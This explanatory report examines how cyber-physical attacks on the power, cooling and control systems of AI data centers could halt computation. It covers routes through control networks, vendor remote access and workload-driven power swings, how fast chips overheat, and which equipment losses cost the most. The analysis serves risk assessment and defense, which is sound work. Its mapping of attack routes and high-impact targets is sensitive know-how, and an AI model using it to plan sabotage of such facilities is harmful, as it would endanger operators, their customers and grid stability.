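# Cyber-physical attacks on the power, cooling and control systems of AI data centers

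## How an AI data center is powered, cooled and controlled

A cyber-physical attack is an attack through computers or networks that is intended to affect physical equipment. The servers in an AI data center depend minute by minute on transformers, batteries, pumps and chillers, and small industrial computers control most of this equipment. An attacker who takes control of those computers, or misleads the staff watching them, can stop the servers without logging in to one. Most thinking about AI data center security concerns the servers rather than the equipment that supports them.

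Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, as opposed to information technology (IT), which handles data. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, counts both building automation and industrial control systems (ICS) as OT. An ICS consists of the sensors, controllers, operator screens and software that together run a physical process. AI data centers use building automation and ICS extensively.

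### From the grid to the chip

Electricity arrives at a data center at thousands of volts and is stepped down to about one volt by the time it enters the processor. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Stanford design for smoothing the power that racks draw, describes the usual sequence. Transformers in an on-site substation lower the voltage of the utility's supply, which is 13.8 kilovolts in the paper's example. The supply is divided by switchgear, the heavy breakers and switches that can connect or isolate whole sections of the site. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), distribution units that each serve a floor or a row, and branch circuits that lead to the racks.

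The UPS consists of batteries and electronics that carry the load from the time grid power fails until the generators start. Those generators usually burn diesel, though Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) also mention gas turbines, fuel cells and larger batteries in *From Grid to Chip*. A control system has to detect the outage, start the generators and switch the load to them before the UPS batteries run down.

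*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site that draws 150 megawatts (MW) and holds about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards. Each main switchboard carries around 3 MW, of which the planners allot 2.7 MW to computing and 0.3 MW to cooling and other mechanical equipment. Power then passes through smaller switchboards and panels to the racks.

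That makes 60 main switchboards, so the loss of one would take out less than 2% of the site's computing power. Meta also treats each hall as a failure domain, a unit that can fail without bringing down its neighbors. The wiring therefore limits the effect of any single electrical fault, but training jobs aren't partitioned this way. In a large synchronized job, every chip waits for the slowest, so a fault in one hall can delay work in all twenty.

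Software provides some of the protection against overload at this site. The combined ratings of the panels beneath a switchboard may exceed the switchboard's own rating, which gives planners freedom in placing racks. Power-management software therefore has to keep the actual load under the switchboard's limit. When a piece of electrical equipment nears its limit, the software lowers the power cap of every accelerator that equipment feeds.

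### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat. A GB200 can draw 1.2 kilowatts (kW), so Meta needs liquid to cool it. The liquid flows through a cold plate, a metal block with internal channels that sits against the chip, and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU contains the pumps, heat exchanger and controls that circulate liquid through server racks. There the heat passes into a second loop, the facility water. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), an operator's guide for customers, describes the two as closed loops that exchange heat but never mix coolant. The facility water carries the heat to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, or to a cooling tower, which releases the heat to the air.

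The best public description of such a system is of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Frontier has 25 CDUs for 74 cabinets, or about one for every three cabinets. Four large pumps circulate the water that carries heat away from the CDUs, and five more heat exchangers transfer that heat to another loop, which runs through five cooling towers.

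In all of these loops, the coolant's rise in temperature equals the heat it picks up divided by the product of its mass flow and its heat capacity, so halving the flow doubles the rise if the heat stays the same. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, used this relation to analyze a year of Frontier's records and calculated that its pumps were moving 2.9 times the minimum thermally safe flow. They regard the surplus as waste and estimate that reducing the flow alone would save about 20% of the cooling system's energy. The surplus is also a safety margin if a pump slows down for any reason, malicious or not, and an operator who reduces the flow to save energy gives up some of that margin.

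Designers add other safeguards. *Designing for AI Workloads*, Sty's 2026 column for mechanical engineers, lists a spare CDU, pipes in a ring so that water can reach a rack by more than one path, leak sensors, and extra coolant (sometimes in a small storage tank) to absorb heat while the central plant catches up.

Not every AI site has the full chain. Meta's 150 MW site, for example, has no facility water loop. Two cooling racks beside each compute rack transfer heat from the liquid to the air of the hall, so the site depends on the building's air handling to remove it. Cooling at all sites runs on electricity. At Meta's site, the fans, pumps and chillers draw on the same main switchboards as the servers, so an electrical fault can also become a cooling fault.

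### Control loops and interlocks

In the basic control loop that NIST describes, a sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the value the operators want (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor makes the correction. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches valves, pumps or breakers.

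A Frontier CDU automatically regulates the coolant it sends to its racks. A sensor measures the coolant's temperature. If the coolant is warmer than the set point, a controller opens a valve wider so that more facility water flows through the heat exchanger and removes more heat. When the temperature falls back, the controller closes the valve a little. A second controller adjusts the speed of the CDU's pumps to hold a steady pressure difference across the loop. It calculates each correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing.

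Brewer and colleagues note that when a disturbance in a CDU moves its valve, the rest of the plant responds. The shared pumps change speed, and after a delay the control system may bring cooling towers into or out of service.

Supervisory software monitors the individual controllers and sends them new set points. For cooling, ventilation and related plant, this software is the building management system (BMS), which NIST calls a building automation system. It gathers readings, raises alarms and keeps records. An operator watches it on a screen and intervenes when something looks wrong. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most industrial data centers still run reactively, with monitoring software that displays the present state and simple controllers that hold temperatures near their set points. Most of that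 software is not precise enough to predict what a changed set point would do. This makes the operators' work harder, and presumably an intruder's too, because an intruder would need process knowledge, an understanding of the particular plant good enough to predict the result of a change.

A controller acts on the readings it receives, so if a reading is false, even a control loop that is working properly will make the wrong correction. Spare equipment does not solve this, because two pumps run by the same controller will receive the same wrong command. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough to protect against a malicious attack.

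Engineers therefore add interlocks, which are protective devices or rules that stop equipment before it reaches a dangerous state, whatever the main controller commands. A protective relay opens a breaker when the current through it is too high, and NIST notes that such relays can usually act on their local programming without instructions from a control center. A chiller has cutouts that stop its compressor at unsafe pressures. Processors slow down when they get too hot. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites go further, with safety systems that have their own sensors, logic and actuators. Historically, these systems had no connection to the ordinary controls. Some newer designs let the two communicate, which is convenient for engineers but weakens the separation.

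How much an interlock helps depends on how independent it is. A mechanical pressure switch has no network port, but a digital relay often does, which makes it an OT device itself. Most interlocks protect equipment by shutting it down. A breaker that trips in time protects the transformer but cuts power to the hall, so interlocks in a data center do more to limit damage than to limit downtime.

### Why plant controls are not just more servers

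NIST gives several reasons why companies often cannot secure this equipment the way they secure office computers. IT equipment lasts three to five years, while OT equipment commonly lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer. Many older controllers lack encryption, error logs or password protection, and may not have the memory to add them. Both the vendor and the user need to test a software fix, and installing it then requires an outage that the operator may have to schedule weeks ahead. Restarting a malfunctioning device is the standard remedy in IT, but it may be unacceptable when cooling depends on that device.

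By NIST's figures, a hall in an AI data center could go through two or three generations of servers while the same controllers ran its chillers. Running the plant also takes different skills from running the servers. Control engineers usually manage the plant's networks, and NIST cautions that security staff who assume those networks are like their own can seriously harm operations.

### What sets AI facilities apart

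Older data centers also have UPSs, chillers and BMSs, and the most visible change in AI data centers is the power each rack uses. Sty puts conventional air-cooled racks at 10 to 20 kW, and Jensen and colleagues put the older processor racks of very large operators at around 30 kW. Both put AI racks at more than 100 kW, and manufacturers are preparing for racks of 1 MW. Because so much heat is concentrated in a small space, AI racks overheat sooner after cooling fails.

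The load also behaves differently from that of a cloud data center, where the ups and downs of many millions of small, unrelated jobs largely cancel out. In training, thousands of GPUs compute together, pause together to exchange results, and start again. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, with each chip making the change within milliseconds. By comparison, *EasyRider* says a fast gas turbine can change its output by perhaps 10 to 20 MW in a minute. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which argues for designing data centers and grids together, points out that the distribution units, substation and grid connection all carry the same synchronized swing. A conventional UPS does little to smooth it, because the batteries are designed to cover a loss of grid power rather than swings that come from the racks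 and last for seconds.

Cooling cannot keep up with changes that fast. Jadhav and Liu say that cooling loops take minutes to respond, and Song and colleagues add that job-scheduling software often runs independently of the cooling controls.

The November update of *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest site it tracks can supply about 1,037 MW to its computing hardware, not counting power for cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By its count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. More of the world's AI computation now depends on any one substation or cooling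 plant, although a large campus has many separate halls and would not necessarily fail all at once.

### Four kinds of harm

Several other dangers to data centers resemble a cyber-physical attack but call for different defenses. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, wants the power and cooling equipment to keep running. Ransomware on the servers also stops computation, but it doesn't involve the chillers or breakers. A bomb or a drone damages equipment directly, not through a computer. These categories sometimes overlap, because an intruder may break into office computers first and reach the power and cooling equipment from there, or steal engineering drawings to prepare for an attack.

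MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogs attackers' techniques, has standard terms for what can go wrong once someone interferes with a control system, and four of them matter most here.

- Loss of view means that operators can no longer see the true state of the plant. The screens in the control room go blank, say, and staff have to walk to each CDU to read its gauges. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) notes that this can happen while the physical process carries on undisturbed.
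- Loss of control means that operators can no longer command the plant. They watch the coolant getting warmer and order a standby chiller to start, and nothing happens. MITRE reserves the word "loss" for a lasting condition, which can persist after the interference has ended, and calls a temporary one "denial".
- False readings, MITRE's "manipulation of view", are worse than blank screens in one respect, because nobody knows to go and look. The display shows a normal temperature while a hall heats up. The reverse also works: MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) describes operators who, misled by bad data, issue the harmful commands themselves, as they would if they shut down a healthy hall because of a false alarm.
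- Damaging commands, or "manipulation of control", are instructions that the equipment carries out as though they were legitimate. Someone raises a temperature set point, or orders a breaker to open under load.

Attackers can combine these methods. NIST lists false information meant to hide an unauthorized change among the incidents an OT system may face. MITRE has a separate entry for the loss of protection, in which an attacker disables the devices that guard against faults. Without a working interlock, a bad command is much more likely to break equipment, and repairing equipment takes far longer than resetting a tripped breaker.

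### Three routes to the plant

The first route is the control network. Plant controls once ran on isolated networks with their own protocols. According to NIST, cheap Ethernet, Internet Protocol and wireless devices have replaced much of that, which lets managers see plant data from their desks and engineers work remotely but removes much of the old isolation. An intruder who reaches the BMS from the business network may gain the same powers as the operator. How much an intruder can do depends on how strictly the site separates its networks and which interlocks work independently of the BMS.

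Suppliers are the second way into these systems. Data center staff do not build their chillers, CDUs or switchgear, and they rarely maintain all of them alone. Many products allow remote diagnosis, which *The Role of Coolant Distribution Units in High-Density Data Centres*, from the trade outlet Digitalisation World, presents as a selling point of CDUs. NIST notes that support for OT sometimes comes only from a single vendor, and that an owner who installs third-party security software without the vendor's approval can lose that support. The owner may therefore have to give remote access to a company whose own security it cannot inspect, and an attacker who compromises one supplier may gain access to many sites.

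The third route requires no access to the plant's controls. Control over what the chips compute also gives control, within limits, over how much power they draw and how much heat they give off. In principle, a hostile customer or an intruder with control of the job scheduler could disturb the electrical plant through the workload alone. *Bit2Watt* (2026) studies GPU workloads as a cyber-physical vulnerability of this kind. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) argues that the volatility of AI loads makes ordinary power swings closer to destabilizing ones, which helps an attacker hide. It adds that where data centers adjust their demand to electricity prices, an attacker could control a very large load indirectly, through the market.

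The route is plausible because data centers can already disturb the grid in ordinary operation. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at its "essential action" level. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden customer-initiated drops in load and to large oscillations, both of which occur within seconds and leave grid operators little or no time to respond. These events are evidence that load swings can physically disturb the grid, but so far only experiments and simulations have tested whether an outsider could cause them on purpose, despite the power caps and smoothing equipment that operators are now adding.

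## How quickly a loss of cooling or power stops computation

The chips in a liquid-cooled rack can keep working for a few seconds to several minutes after their cooling fails, depending mainly on how much coolant there is and whether it is still moving. When the power fails, batteries usually keep the servers running but often don't supply the pumps that cool them.

### The heat balance

When coolant takes in heat that it cannot pass on, it warms at a rate that depends on the heat, the mass of the coolant and its specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree):

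rate of warming = heat input ÷ (mass × specific heat)

If a rack puts 130 kW of heat into a loop holding 100 kg of water, the water warms by about 0.31 °C a second and takes about 64 seconds to rise by 20 °C. Water has a specific heat of about 4,190 joules per kilogram per °C, so warming the whole loop by one degree takes about 419,000 joules, and the rack supplies 130,000 joules every second.

The 130 kW figure is realistic. Orbis Electric's *Meeting NVIDIA at the Chiller-less Goal Line in 2026*, a vendor's page, gives 132 kW for a rack of GB200 GPUs, of which 115 kW goes into liquid and the rest into air. At 115 kW, the same temperature rise takes 73 seconds. The 100 kg figure is an assumption, and the time is proportional to it.

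Whether a 20 °C rise in coolant temperature matters depends on how hot the chips already were. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), which extends a building simulation program, estimates chip temperature as the temperature of the incoming coolant plus the chip's heat multiplied by a thermal resistance. If that resistance is 0.03 °C per watt, a 1.2 kW chip runs 36 °C hotter than the incoming coolant, or at 76 °C when the coolant arrives at 40 °C. If the flow stays the same, the chip warms by as much as the coolant does and reaches 96 °C after the 64 seconds. For comparison, *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites working temperatures of about 50 to 72 °C for air-cooled AI chips and says that one older GPU starts to slow down at about 85 °C.

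The calculation assumes that the pumps still circulate coolant but the CDU no longer receives cold facility water. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a fuller heat balance that also counts the chips, cold plates and copper pipework, and subtracts the heat that escapes into the room. Copper absorbs less than a tenth as much heat per kilogram as water does, so another 100 kg of copper stores about as much heat as 9 kg of water for the same temperature rise. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant for the company's Rubin servers is a quarter propylene glycol, which makes its specific heat a few percent lower than that of pure water.

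A tank of chilled water adds much more time. With a tonne of water for each rack instead of 100 kg, the 20 °C rise would take almost 11 minutes. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports the engineering consultancy Cundall's simulations of a complete loss of grid power. In one case with no buffer tanks and no UPS power for the cooling equipment, temperatures passed the limits set by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, within seconds. With enough storage, the water reaching the CDUs stayed within acceptable limits. Cundall sells this kind of analysis, but it checked the model against a live test and found that the predicted water temperatures at the tanks were within 0.2 °C of those measured.

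### When the coolant stops moving

If the pumps stop, most of the water in the loop can't reach the chips, so the cold plates absorb the heat at first. If each 1.2 kW chip has half a kilogram of copper on top of it, the copper warms by about 6 °C a second, and a margin of 30 °C lasts about five seconds. In practice it lasts somewhat longer, because the pumps take a moment to wind down and the water trapped in the plate also absorbs some heat.

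Davis and Bizo (2023) give similar estimates in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, a report from the Uptime Institute's research arm. They estimate that a pump failure affects servers with ordinary cold plates within seconds, servers with cold plates in which the coolant boils after about 30 to 60 seconds, and servers submerged in a tank of fluid after minutes. Vertiv, which sells the protection it recommends, says in *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in less than one second. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic unless the chip is already close to its limit or its cold plate is very light.

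*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) reports the best experiment, in which both circulation pumps were switched off on a rack of 14 servers at Binghamton University. At full load, the most powerful chips began to slow themselves down after 23 seconds when the coolant started at 45 °C, and after 34 seconds when it started at 20 °C. At a quarter of full load, they lasted 56 and 82 seconds respectively, and idle chips lasted more than five minutes. The chips' load therefore affected the time more than the coolant's starting temperature did.

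Those chips had a design power of 160 watts, less than a seventh of what a GB200 can draw. A modern chip should reach its limit sooner, unless its cold plate is proportionally heavier. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research proposals with a deadline in December 2025, says there are no published data on how fast a liquid-cooled system can safely warm after a failure. It asks for new tests with chips of up to about 1,000 watts. NVIDIA's Rubin servers accept coolant at up to 45 °C, which saves a great deal of energy on chillers, but a chip that starts warmer can heat up less before reaching its limit.

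### An older air-cooled room

*The Heat Is On But The CRACs Are Off... Now What?* (Dickens, 2013) models a typical older room with 12-foot ceilings, 30 square feet of floor per rack and racks of about 1.5 kW. The modeled room stayed within its allowed temperature range through a power failure. The floor, the walls and the metal in the servers absorb heat as well as the air. Each rack's share of the room holds roughly 12 kg of air, and if that air alone absorbed the rack's heat, it would warm by 0.12 °C a second, or 20 °C in less than three minutes.

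ASHRAE says that air-cooled servers have thermal time constants of 5 to 10 minutes, which is about how long they take to go most of the way to a new temperature. It contrasts them with liquid-cooled servers, which last roughly 30 seconds in tests before they slow down.

Older rooms warmed slowly after losing cooling because their racks produced so little heat; the air had little to do with it. When Dickens tripled the power from 1.5 kW to 4.5 kW per rack, the air entering the servers rose from 25 °C to more than 38 °C within 30 seconds of the fans stopping. An AI rack gives off nearly 90 times as much heat as a 1.5 kW rack. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder add in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* that several energy-saving practices, including warmer supply air and enclosures that separate hot and cold air, may also make air-cooled rooms heat up faster.

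### Slowdown, then shutdown

A GPU measures its own temperature and reacts in stages. NVIDIA's manual for its GPU monitoring tool describes three thresholds. Above the first, the maximum operating temperature, software lowers the clock speed a little. At the second, the hardware cuts the clock speed by half or more, and at the third, the GPU turns itself off. The thresholds vary by model. For one fan-cooled card, a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature* lists 88 °C for the operating limit, 92 °C for the hardware slowdown and 95 °C for shutdown.

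A slower chip gives off less heat, so the slowdown delays overheating. If it halves the heat from our 130 kW rack, the coolant warms by 0.16 °C a second instead of 0.31 °C. In the Binghamton experiment, the slowdown alone was enough to hold the chips at a steady high temperature, because the still water and the circuit board could carry away the little heat they still produced. A 1.2 kW chip at half power produces almost four times as much heat as each of those chips did at full power, so it would probably keep warming until it shut down.

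Overheating slows a large training job well before any chip turns off, because a synchronized job waits for its slowest chips. *Lit Silicon* (2025) calls these hot, slow GPUs stragglers. If one hall ran at half speed, each round of computing in a job across Meta's whole site would take roughly twice as long. The operator's best response is to remove the hot servers from the job. Some monitoring software does this automatically. NVIDIA's *Runbook* describes a monitor that treats a GPU at its hardware slowdown temperature as a fatal fault and takes its server out of service.

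It is less clear that operators could move the work elsewhere in time. ASHRAE has advised them to prepare to do so before the servers slow down, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes the same kind of heat calculation, which also applies on the ground, for a 5 kW computing unit weighing 25 kg. The unit would use up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. The paper concludes that moving work is useful for keeping a service running but too slow to protect the chips, so the hardware has to cut the power within a few seconds.

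### When hardware could still break

A loss of cooling is far more likely to interrupt computation than to ruin a hall full of GPUs, because GPUs shut down when they overheat. The temperature sensor and shutdown logic are built into each GPU and work independently of the building management system (BMS). An attacker who takes over the building's controls can therefore stop the cooling without gaining control of the chips' internal protection.

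The protection isn't perfect, though. Davis and Bizo list chip damage, along with slowdown and shutdown, as a possible result of pump failure, and ASHRAE has warned that very rapid temperature spikes might damage hardware. Neither says how often this happens. Vertiv points out that memory, power regulators and storage may have weaker protection than the processors, so heat building up around them may do more harm. This is plausible, particularly where some server parts still depend on air from the same failed cooling plant.

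Heat can also shorten a component's life without destroying it immediately. Alkharabsheh and colleagues say that prolonged high temperatures eventually make a chip less reliable. Dickens quotes an Uptime Institute engineer on "wounded servers" that fail some time after an overheating incident. An operator might therefore restore normal operation and then lose more servers than usual over the next few months.

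Leaks can destroy hardware at any temperature. Davis and Bizo write that water inside a server quickly causes short circuits, usually ruins the whole machine and may spill onto others in the rack. Staff will probably have to shut down every server on that coolant loop to isolate and repair the leak. Davis and Bizo rate the likelihood of a leak as low to moderate in ordinary operation, and it rises with more pipe connections and more frequent maintenance.

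### The gap between batteries and generators

A server with no backup stops within a few hundredths of a second of losing power, about as long as the capacitors in its power supply last. With a UPS, the running time is the energy in the batteries divided by the load. The 2.7 MW computing load of one main switchboard at Meta's site would drain a 225 kWh battery in five minutes. Designers commonly provide enough battery capacity for about five to fifteen minutes at full load, although some newer systems hold less.

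The batteries normally last more than long enough for the generators to start. In Dickens' model, the first generator takes up load ten seconds after the outage begins. If the generators never start, the servers stop when the batteries run out, regardless of cooling.

Davis and Bizo say that most data centers put their computers on UPS power but leave the cooling off it to save money, and ASHRAE describes the same practice for pumps and chillers. When grid power fails, the cooling therefore stops until the generators have started, which can take up to a minute. This is usually harmless in an air-cooled hall, but in 60 seconds our 130 kW rack would warm its 100 kg of water by almost 19 °C if the CDU's own pumps were still running. If the pumps have lost power too, the chips have only seconds before they overheat. The chips may shut down even if the UPS works as designed, because its batteries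 keep them producing heat while nothing removes it.

Putting only the cooling system's fans and pumps on battery power considerably extends the time available. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* describes a Dell paper on air-cooled rooms in which this increased the time from ten seconds to five minutes at 350 watts per square foot.

Chillers take much longer to recover than pumps. In Dickens' model, the pumps and fans are running again within half a minute, and the cold water left in the pipes provides normal cooling for another one to five minutes before warm water arrives. The chillers do not all reach full output until seven and a half minutes after the outage, and the room gets properly cold water a minute after that. About 800 kg of water would be needed to absorb a 130 kW rack's heat for those eight and a half minutes, with no other cooling,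 without warming by more than 20 °C. Wild warns that very hot water returning from the servers can also raise the pressure inside a restarted chiller enough that it shuts down again after a few minutes. A power cut of a few seconds could therefore cause a much longer cooling failure.

### How much work a training run loses

A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart after an interruption. When the chips stop, the run loses whatever it has computed since the last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce that loss, but saving each one takes time away from training.

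In 1974 the computer scientist John Young published a simple formula for the best compromise. Suppose that a job saves its state every T minutes, that each save takes C minutes, and that failures arrive at random, M minutes apart on average. The job spends a fraction C/T of its time on saving. An average failure comes halfway through an interval and wastes T/2 minutes of work, which is a fraction T/(2M) of the total. The sum of these two fractions is smallest when

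T = √(2 × C × M)

If each save takes one minute and failures are ten hours (600 minutes) apart, T is √1,200, or about 35 minutes. A stop at a random moment then loses about 17 minutes of work on average, and at most about 35 minutes if it comes just before a save.

Young's formula assumes that failures are fairly rare. If something stopped the same job every hour, the best interval between checkpoints would drop to 11 minutes, and saving and repeated work together would take up 18% of the time, compared with 6% in the first example. Restarts would add to that. The estimate also depends on where the checkpoints are stored. Some operators keep the most recent ones in the servers' memory because it is fast, but a power failure across the whole site would erase them, and the job would have to go back to an older copy on disk.

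Restarting often accounts for most of the delay. Staff have to restore cooling, find the servers that did not restart properly, load the checkpoint onto thousands of chips and resume the job. When a server's monitor takes it out of service for overheating, NVIDIA recommends a 15-minute test under heavy load to check whether the fault is real.

Inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model, has no comparable safety margin. The affected chips stop serving users at once, and any answers in progress are lost. But inference servers mostly work independently. If one of Meta's 20 halls failed, an inference service spread evenly across the site would lose 5% of its capacity, while a training job across the whole site would stop until the operator restarted it on the remaining chips. Inference can also resume sooner, and another site can take over the requests if it has spare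 capacity. Davis and Bizo similarly distinguish batch computing, where an interruption may not affect revenue directly, from services that must respond to users around the clock.

### Why repair time sets the cost

The computation lost while a site is down equals the share of its chips that cannot run multiplied by the time until they can run again. For most kinds of equipment failure, this is far more than the loss of the work done since the last checkpoint.

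If nothing has broken, operators need only reset breakers, restart the cooling and reload the jobs, which might take hours. Technicians can replace a failed pump within a day or so if there is a spare on site, but otherwise it may take weeks. Large chillers are often built to order, so replacing one can take months, although the operator may be able to rent a temporary unit.

Large transformers take the longest to replace. Song and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency (IEA) finding that average delivery times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. The IEA has put the wait for a large power transformer at up to four years. Song and colleagues also note that a data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, and that electrical infrastructure such as transformers and power lines takes longer. A site that lost a large transformer and had no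 spare could in principle wait longer for a replacement than the data center took to build.

The table applies this arithmetic to a site with 83,000 GPUs, like Meta's. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour. The repair times are illustrative assumptions, and the calculation leaves out any spare equipment that could take over.

| What is lost | Share of the site | Time | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
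| Work since the last checkpoint | All | 17 minutes | 24,000 |
| Restart with nothing broken | All | 1 hour | 83,000 |
| Pumps that cool one hall | 1/20 | 1 week | 700,000 |
| One main switchboard | 1/60 | 30 days | 1 million |
| Chillers for one building | 1/5 | 90 days | 36 million |
| A transformer supplying half the site | 1/2 | 2 years | 730 million |

A week without pumps in a single hall loses about 30 times as much computation as the entire site loses by returning to its last checkpoint, and losing the transformer loses about 30,000 times as much. Better checkpoints would barely change these totals. The larger losses are also much less likely, because they require equipment to break, not just stop, and interlocks and spare equipment help prevent them. An operator with a spare chiller might lose no computation if a chiller fails.

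An attack can also take longer to recover from than an accident that causes the same physical damage. Staff can replace a worn-out pump and resume work, but if someone has tampered with its controller, they also have to find out what else the intruder changed before they can trust the plant with a full load. The chips may stand idle in the meantime, even if every pump and chiller works.

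## What accidental data-center failures show

Accidents are the best public evidence of what happens when a working data center loses cooling or power. An attack that disabled the same equipment would have the same physical consequences. In recent cases, the failure of a few chillers has halted services for eight hours to several days. Accidents are much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed.

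### A lightning strike in Sydney

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Sydney, and the grid voltage briefly dipped. Twenty chillers went into a fault state. According to Microsoft's review, quoted by the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics, some restarted automatically, but 13 needed a manual restart.

The chillers were on the roofs, and only three people on the night shift were available to reset them, so the team went from building to building. By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the loop was so hot that an interlock, which protects the chillers from damage, kept them from starting. Those five were among the seven that served two neighboring halls, which together needed at least four.

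The voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC. Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) puts the first monitoring reports of storage failures at 10:30 and Microsoft's decision to shut down both halls at 11:34. Some equipment had already turned itself off. The water cooled once the servers stopped heating it, and the chillers were running again by 12:12. The halls were back at normal temperature by 13:30 and fully powered by 15:10. Most services had recovered by 22:40, 14 hours after the dip, but a few that relied on damaged or slow-to-recover storage and databases took until September 3.

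The interlock protected the chillers but prolonged the outage. Turning off some servers sooner might have kept the water cool enough for the last five chillers to restart.

In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed insufficient staffing (Legal IT Insider, *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*), and it temporarily raised the night team from three to seven. It later concluded that three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers that carried the most heat. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, said the software should have restarted the chillers without anyone having to go up to the roof. Microsoft has since changed that software.

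Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, told DCD that he had been involved in an incident similar to Microsoft's. Spare equipment failed to take over after a power disturbance, and the water soon became too hot for the chillers to start.

### Spare units that fail together

The two Sydney halls had three more chillers than they needed, but a single cause disabled several that were supposed to back each other up. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

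Suppose that each of seven chillers has a 5% chance of failing to restart after a voltage dip. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least four fail, which would leave the halls short of cooling, is about 1 in 5,000. If instead a tenth of each chiller's failures come from a flaw that stops all seven at once, the chance of losing them all is a tenth of 5%, or 1 in 200, about 25 times as high. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why an eighth chiller of the same type would help so little. It would reduce the risk from independent failures, but the 1 in 200 chance that the shared flaw stops every chiller would remain.

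The shared cause can also be a mistake by staff. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on CME Group's futures markets for more than ten hours. *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) describes the cooling as "N+2", meaning two more units than the load requires. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose, reaching more than 100 °F (38 °C) according to *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

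The two spare units didn't prevent the outage, presumably because they depended on the same towers or the same procedure. Bipasha Dey reported for Reuters that CyrusOne then installed more backup cooling. That will help only if the new equipment doesn't have the same weakness.

Weather can affect every cooling unit on a site. A heat wave in September 2022 caused "the total shutdown of physical equipment" at Twitter's Sacramento data center, according to an internal memo quoted by VentureBeat. Grid disturbances can affect many sites at once, as in the sudden loss of data center load in Virginia in July 2024, which Harvard's Belfer Center mentions in discussing grid reliability.

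### Why recovery takes so long

*A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026), by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gives a customer's account of a cooling failure at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in northern Virginia. At 7:20 PM Eastern time on May 7, several chillers in one hall failed at the same time, and the affected racks shut down automatically to prevent heat damage. Nearly all trading on Coinbase stopped 28 minutes after the chillers failed.

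Coinbase's matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, ran on five servers in one building. It needed at least three of them to process trades, and three went down at 9:29 PM. Engineers had to change the code and set up replacements elsewhere, which took until just after midnight. Trading stayed closed for almost four more hours, largely because a separate AWS messaging service had failed to recover automatically. The last backlog cleared at 2:00 PM the next day, nearly 19 hours after the chillers failed.

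Coinbase had put the five servers close together for speed. AI developers put the chips for a training run close together for much the same reason, so they face a similar tradeoff. Unlike Coinbase, a developer whose run fills an entire site probably can't find enough spare chips elsewhere to continue.

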